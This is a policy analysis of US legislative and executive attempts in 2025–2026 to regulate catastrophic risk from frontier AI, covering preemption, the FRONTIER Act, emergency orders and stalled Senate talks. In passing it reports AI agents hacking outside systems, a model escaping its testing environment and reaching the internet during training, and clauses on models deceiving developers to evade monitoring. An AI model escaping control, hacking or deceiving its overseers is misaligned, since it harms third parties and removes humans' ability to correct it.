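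Opposition to the AI moratorium was broad. According to Cantwell's statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the state officials who objected included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. But the 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision once it was clearly lost.

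House leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws. On November 17 there were reports that they were considering adding preemption to the defense bill, and Trump backed the idea the next day, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. On December 2, Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said they were still looking for another place to put it.

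Trump then acted without Congress. He signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An order cannot repeal a state law, so he directed officials to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
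- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers would draft a law to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the order. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own use of AI.

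Trump wanted the national framework to protect children, copyright and communities and to prevent censorship. His order did not mention catastrophic risk or testing frontier models. The closest it came to imposing a federal duty on AI developers was requiring the commission to decide whether to adopt a disclosure standard.

The moratorium fight may have crowded out a federal regulator, because it occupied the people whose support a regulator would have needed. Cruz spent weeks promoting the moratorium, and Cantwell and Blackburn spent weeks fighting it. In a letter opposing the second attempt at a moratorium, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) complained that the federal government had yet to "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law. That is a fair criticism of the leaders who gave these bills no floor time, but not of the sponsors. However, the earlier proposals had failed before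 the moratorium fight began, and nobody has shown that S. 2938 would have had a hearing without it.

The fight over preemption may have helped supporters of a regulator. Transformer argued that preemption failed twice because it came without a meaningful federal standard, and that the industry would have to concede far more next time. Leamer had already endorsed a framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. Supporters of federal oversight had little to offer unwilling Republicans in 2024, but by the end of 2025 they could offer votes for preemption in return for federal rules. However, both sides could also hold out for better terms, and they reached no deal that year.

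### The arguments against a new federal body

Opponents also had arguments on the merits, which apply with most force to the stricter proposals.

Cruz said in July 2024 that the existential dangers of AI "are all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage. This was true, and it is reasonable to want evidence before letting officials block a product. But the institute he opposed would have gathered that evidence. If the government waits for a catastrophe before studying the risk, it may not learn that AI can help make a pandemic weapon until one has caused a pandemic. The incidents of 2026 have weakened his argument on loss of control.

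He also argued that regulation would push innovation to China. Reviews under S. 5616 or S. 2938 could take months, which would be a disadvantage in a close race. The institute's supporters cited the same rivalry as a reason to create it, warning in their October letter that without an American institute other countries might "write the rules". Security also matters, because a foreign laboratory that steals an American model gets the benefit of the lead without developing the model itself. Competition with China is a good reason to set short deadlines, but a poor one for rejecting voluntary tests or better protection of model weights.

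Others thought existing law was enough. In 2023, Cruz warned against a "new regulatory superstructure" created out of fear, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. Existing agencies do have relevant powers over lending and medical software. But Romney's group included a finding in S. 5616 that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to the gravest risks, and opponents did not identify an agency that had those authorities. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the moratorium, since some existing AI law was state law that Cruz wanted to suspend.

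Voluntary standards were a possible compromise. Frank Torres, a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Roll Call that standards help only if companies adopt them, and that the protections for cars, airlines and drugs are "not voluntary". His comparison supports compulsory rules, but regulators in those industries have tests they trust, and in 2024 nobody had equally good tests for the worst AI risks.

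The last objection was that regulation would hurt small developers and protect large ones. The compute threshold in S. 5616 and S. 2938 excludes nearly all small developers, but the critics were right about small companies that modify a very large open model. The sponsors could have fixed this by exempting minor modifications. The institute bills did not raise this problem, and Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI signed the letter supporting them.

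## 2026: new proposals and stalled Senate talks

Some of the reasons given for the earlier failures weakened in 2026. AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside companies and government websites, so opponents could no longer call the danger entirely theoretical. Employees of leading developers warned the public about their companies' products. Cruz, who had fought even a voluntary institute, joined talks on binding rules. But by early December, Congress had not put any federal body in charge of catastrophic AI risk.

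### Executive action without a new law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it.

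Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. Researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills describes the letter as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. Anthropic withdrew both models until the controls ended.

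In October, Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company that has seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market has a strong reason to volunteer for assessment. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The executive branch therefore had a power much like the one Romney's group wanted to give Commerce, but without the safeguards in their bill, S. 5616. The bill would have required officials to explain a ban, finish each review within 90 days and hear an appeal. The 2026 arrangement also gave developers no published test to pass. Export controls are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because an agent can escape during training even if its developer never offers it to a foreign customer.

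This should have made a statute attractive both to members who wanted oversight, since it could make that oversight permanent, and to members who feared arbitrary government, since it could set limits. One House bill tried to make oversight permanent and limit it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their broad draft in June as *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have codified CAISI. It would also have displaced some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a Roll Call report republished by ArcaMax, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

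The two sponsors developed part of that draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

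The FRONTIER Act would place a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, where Romney's group had wanted its review office. The Commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, which is in the same department and already tests frontier models. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would deal with CAISI, but if only the FRONTIER Act passed, the under secretary would have no guaranteed access to CAISI's staff.

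A company's duties would depend on its size as well as its models. Each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
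| Very large frontier developer | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

These tiers largely answer the complaint that regulation would crush startups. A small company that modified a very large open model might have to report incidents, but it would not have to pay for audits. However, the revenue test would let a laboratory spend $20 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier if it sold almost nothing. Such a company might release no products while running very capable models internally, and officials would have no safety plan or audit to examine. It would be better to base the tiers on spending alone.

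The under secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. This seems a mistake, since developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. The bill tells the under secretary to consider that trend when adjusting the thresholds, but the only change it allows, raising them, would make the problem worse.

### Licensed inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that inspect the largest developers, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework would have licensed the developers themselves. The inspectors would get access to a company's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. They would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, while the yearly auditor would mainly check whether the company followed its own plan.

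The bill defines "good enough" as safety measures that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because the bill gives inspectors no method for weighing one against the other. If a model would speed up drug research but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, one inspector might accept that chance and another might not. The under secretary would have to supply a method when deciding which inspectors to license.

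Each company would hire its own inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. To counter this, officials would write conflict-of-interest rules and could order extra assessments, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would study the inspectors' independence every year. An inspector that approved a dangerous model could lose its license but would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so victims would have little legal recourse against it.

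After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to tell the inspector how it planned to respond. The inspector would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the company would send that opinion to the under secretary. But the bill does not clearly require the company to make the recommended repairs. Officials could fine it for failing to answer and could do much more in an emergency, but their power in other cases is uncertain. S. 2938, the Energy Department bill, has a similar weakness.

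### Reporting a loss of control

The FRONTIER Act does more than the earlier bills to make sure that officials hear about a loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone obtains, changes or removes a model's weights without authorization;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
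- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The June draft allowed 15 days for reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill. In September, an OpenAI model reached the internet during training. A report would have been due around September 23 under the 72-hour rule, two days before the company published its account. The 15-day rule would have let OpenAI wait until October 5, after it had restarted the work it paused.

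The third item does not require an injury, so it is broader than California's rule. But the bill never defines "loss of control". OpenAI could have argued that its staff kept control because they eventually stopped the model, while officials could have cited the failed automatic shutdown as a loss of control. S. 2938 defined the term so broadly that almost any error qualified, and the FRONTIER Act leaves companies to decide what it means. The under secretary should at least publish examples.

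The deception clause, like the one in S. 2938, fails to cover deception of outsiders. But the sponsors improved on both S. 5616 and S. 2938 by excluding evaluation from the definition of deployment, so a company could lend a model to outside testers without first meeting the conditions for release.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and internal use as well as release, and the secretary could issue it without waiting for the developer to submit anything. None of the 2023–2025 proposals clearly gave officials this power, the one most relevant to the runaway agent.

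The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. If the company received a provisional order on March 1 and asked for a hearing on March 11, the last day allowed, the secretary would have to decide by April 10. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and the secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

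Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum under S. 5616, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The legal test is demanding, however. A catastrophic risk means a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes by a poorly supervised model, or a model evading control. OpenAI's September breach would probably not have justified an order, because the model only consulted a chatbot. A demanding test seems right for a power this strong. An order might also come too late for the runaway agent, because a developer that stops its own copy of a model can't necessarily remove copies from other people's servers.

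The emergency clause would also restrain the president. Federal officials could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this clause, and a company could challenge any other action taken on that ground in court. The government could not easily use export law as a substitute. But officials might avoid the restriction by claiming a less urgent danger, which would leave them freer to act in the milder case. Congress should close that gap if it wants one set of rules for stopping a model.

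### State laws and the House calendar

In return for these duties, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws. The preemption clause has no end date, unlike the June draft's, which had a three-year limit. It is also unclear whether the clause would override existing laws such as California's, because a court would have to decide what counts as a "new" obligation.

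State attorneys general would be able to sue companies that broke the reporting and audit rules, and could choose to receive the federal reports. Hawley and Blumenthal had suggested similar state enforcement in 2023.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought the bill better than the June draft but still in need of "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called it "not perfect" when he introduced it. In August, he sought a September markup and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

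### Other bills from the summer

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061 on July 21, two days before the FRONTIER Act. Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST and involve the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing. Companies would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, a tenth of the minimum under S. 2938.

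Warner's bill defines a frontier model by high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The definition has no compute threshold, so it would cover an efficient model that needed little compute. It also includes models that someone "could" modify to perform that well, such as an open model whose safeguards a user could remove. But a developer can't be sure before training that its model will qualify, and the 21-day rule matters only near release. The NSA would have more expertise in guarding secrets than most agencies, though the collection of weights would still be a target for spies.

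Other members focused on shutting models down. A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred a kill switch controlled by companies. Either version could help with a model that its developer can still reach, but tests and monitoring would still be needed because somebody has to notice the problem before using the switch.

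### The Senate talks in September

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened humanity's existence, Solender reported. The warnings renewed interest in existing proposals. As of September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, a Senate safety bill with sponsors from both parties looked possible within a week.

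Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Majority Leader John Thune. They discussed a duty of care, which would require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The Commerce secretary could have asked a company for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let officials block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported.

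A duty of care could cover more than S. 5616's closed list of weapons and cyber risks. For example, if other developers isolated their training systems from the internet, officials could ask why one company had not. The duty would also adapt to new technology better than a fixed list of tests. But companies would not know exactly what the law required, and an official who disliked a company could keep demanding more proof. A short list of mandatory precautions, such as a working shutdown system, would reduce both problems.

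The negotiators soon disagreed again over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). They also disputed who would run the tests. By then, members of Congress had proposed giving the job to the developers themselves, Commerce's testing center, the Energy Department, licensed private inspectors or the NSA. The choice affects how independent the tests are, who holds the model weights and which congressional committees oversee the work.

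On September 15, Axios published Hawley and Blumenthal's letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote. Their finished bill had been in Cruz's committee for almost a year, and Cruz and Klobuchar were still trying to agree on a text of their own.

The next day, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and Schumer. The groups wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations before companies used advanced models, even internally. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law, according to ARI (2026). That demand conflicted with the Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act, which both used preemption to win support from people who disliked regulation.

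Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent for his kill-switch bill on the same day. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

In the House, Trahan and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. He did not want to "smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

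On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### A White House pledge and a blocked bill

Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private the same day. The executives signed a commitment to safety values that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The commitment described "layers of controls and audits" that companies should have, but it gave no federal body the power to check the audits or punish a company for skipping them.

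Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning models produce as they work, so investigators could see why an agent acted as it did.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said criminal hacking laws might be hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had been careful. Hawley announced a narrower bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill revived his 2023 idea of letting people sue. Hawley still supported S. 2938, and Blumenthal urged action on it at the hearing.

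The Republicans who spoke were less eager to regulate. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, thought members increasingly understood that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Warner tried to pass a Democratic bill, separate from his July proposal, to create an AI Safety Board. Cruz objected and blocked it, but Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service.

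### New drafts after the standstill

Cantwell issued her own framework in October. In November, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order companies to correct problems, giving them an option between an inspector's advice and an emergency shutdown. The revisions also deal with reports of models that deceive their developers.

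On November 19, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office. The Congress had about six weeks left, so the outline was more useful as preparation for 2027 than for passing a law in 2026.

The table shows how some of the 2026 proposals resemble earlier ones, though a resemblance does not prove that the drafters copied an older text.

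| 2026 proposal | Who would act | Strongest power | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary | Suspend training, internal use or release in an emergency | Registration and incident reporting from the 2023 framework; a Commerce official from S. 5616 |
| Trahan's November revisions | Office of AI Security in Commerce | Order corrections, in addition to the powers above | S. 5616's specialized office |
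| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Commerce secretary | Block an unsafe model | S. 5616's power to ban a release |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Risk board at NIST, and the NSA | Demand registration and weights before release | S. 2938's compulsory testing |
| House shutdown bill | Department of Homeland Security | Order a dangerous system to shut down | None of the four |

Two older bills, S. 2938 and Cantwell and Young's reintroduced *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), were also still pending. H.R. 9363, the only proposal known to have cleared a committee, would give CAISI no power over companies.

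### Which explanations held up

Members had incidents to point to in 2026, and several Republicans had backed binding rules, so lack of concern cannot explain the year's failures. A shortage of time explains some of what happened in September, when alarm peaked about seven weeks before an election and the House was about to leave, but not why S. 2938 went without a committee vote for the first eight months of the year.

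Cruz still mattered a great deal, but it is harder to say he was simply obstructing. By his own account he wanted to move forward, and the draft he was negotiating included a stronger power than anything in the institute bill he had fought in 2024. The committee chair's willingness to regulate was not enough, because the two parties had to agree on what to regulate and what the states would give up. His objection to Warner's bill suggests that he wanted a law on his own terms.

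The evidence that the president and House leaders impeded legislation is much stronger for 2026 than for 2025. Trump publicly dismissed the danger, and Johnson chose not to use his control of the House schedule to advance a bill. Republican senators who supported a strong bill would have taken a political risk for something the House might never consider. This probably weakened the Senate talks, though Cruz and Klobuchar did not blame Trump for the standstill.

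It remains unclear whether the companies helped or hindered particular bills. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members and wanted a law that "materially raises the safety bar". Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, which OpenAI said it had received only five days before the hearing. The White House pledge may have made a statute seem less urgent to some members, but Kim drew the opposite conclusion.

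Preemption had been a separate fight, but it was now part of the negotiations over federal regulation. In 2025, its supporters had offered almost nothing in exchange for overriding state laws. In 2026, they offered federal duties and emergency powers. This was a more serious offer, but it still divided the people who wanted regulation, because some would rather keep strong state laws than accept a weaker national one.

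### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won heavily in the November elections and will take the majority when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 will lapse on that day unless they pass first. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

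The new majority can investigate companies sooner than it can regulate them, because a committee needs only its own majority to demand documents. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the year. The law firm also warns them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which must match what they tell Congress and regulators.

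Trump will remain president and could still veto a Democratic bill. In the Senate, any contested AI bill will still need 60 votes. A bill written only for Democrats would therefore probably fail, even if a Republican chair could no longer block a markup.

Democrats must also decide which House committee should do the work. Solender reported in September that Lieu had privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the chamber. A select committee, which is a temporary panel for a particular subject, could examine laboratory safety, cyberattacks and weapons risks together, whereas House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

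The dispute is partly about control, because standing committees already have the power to write AI bills and their chairs would have to share attention and perhaps authority with the new panel. Unless the House gave it legislative power, a select committee could only investigate and recommend, and the standing committees would still have to take up any bill. Lieu and Obernolte led an AI task force in 2024 but did not get their own bill to the floor. A new panel would be most useful if the House let it subpoena incident records, which companies have disclosed only in part, and gave it an early deadline for sending a bill to the standing committees.
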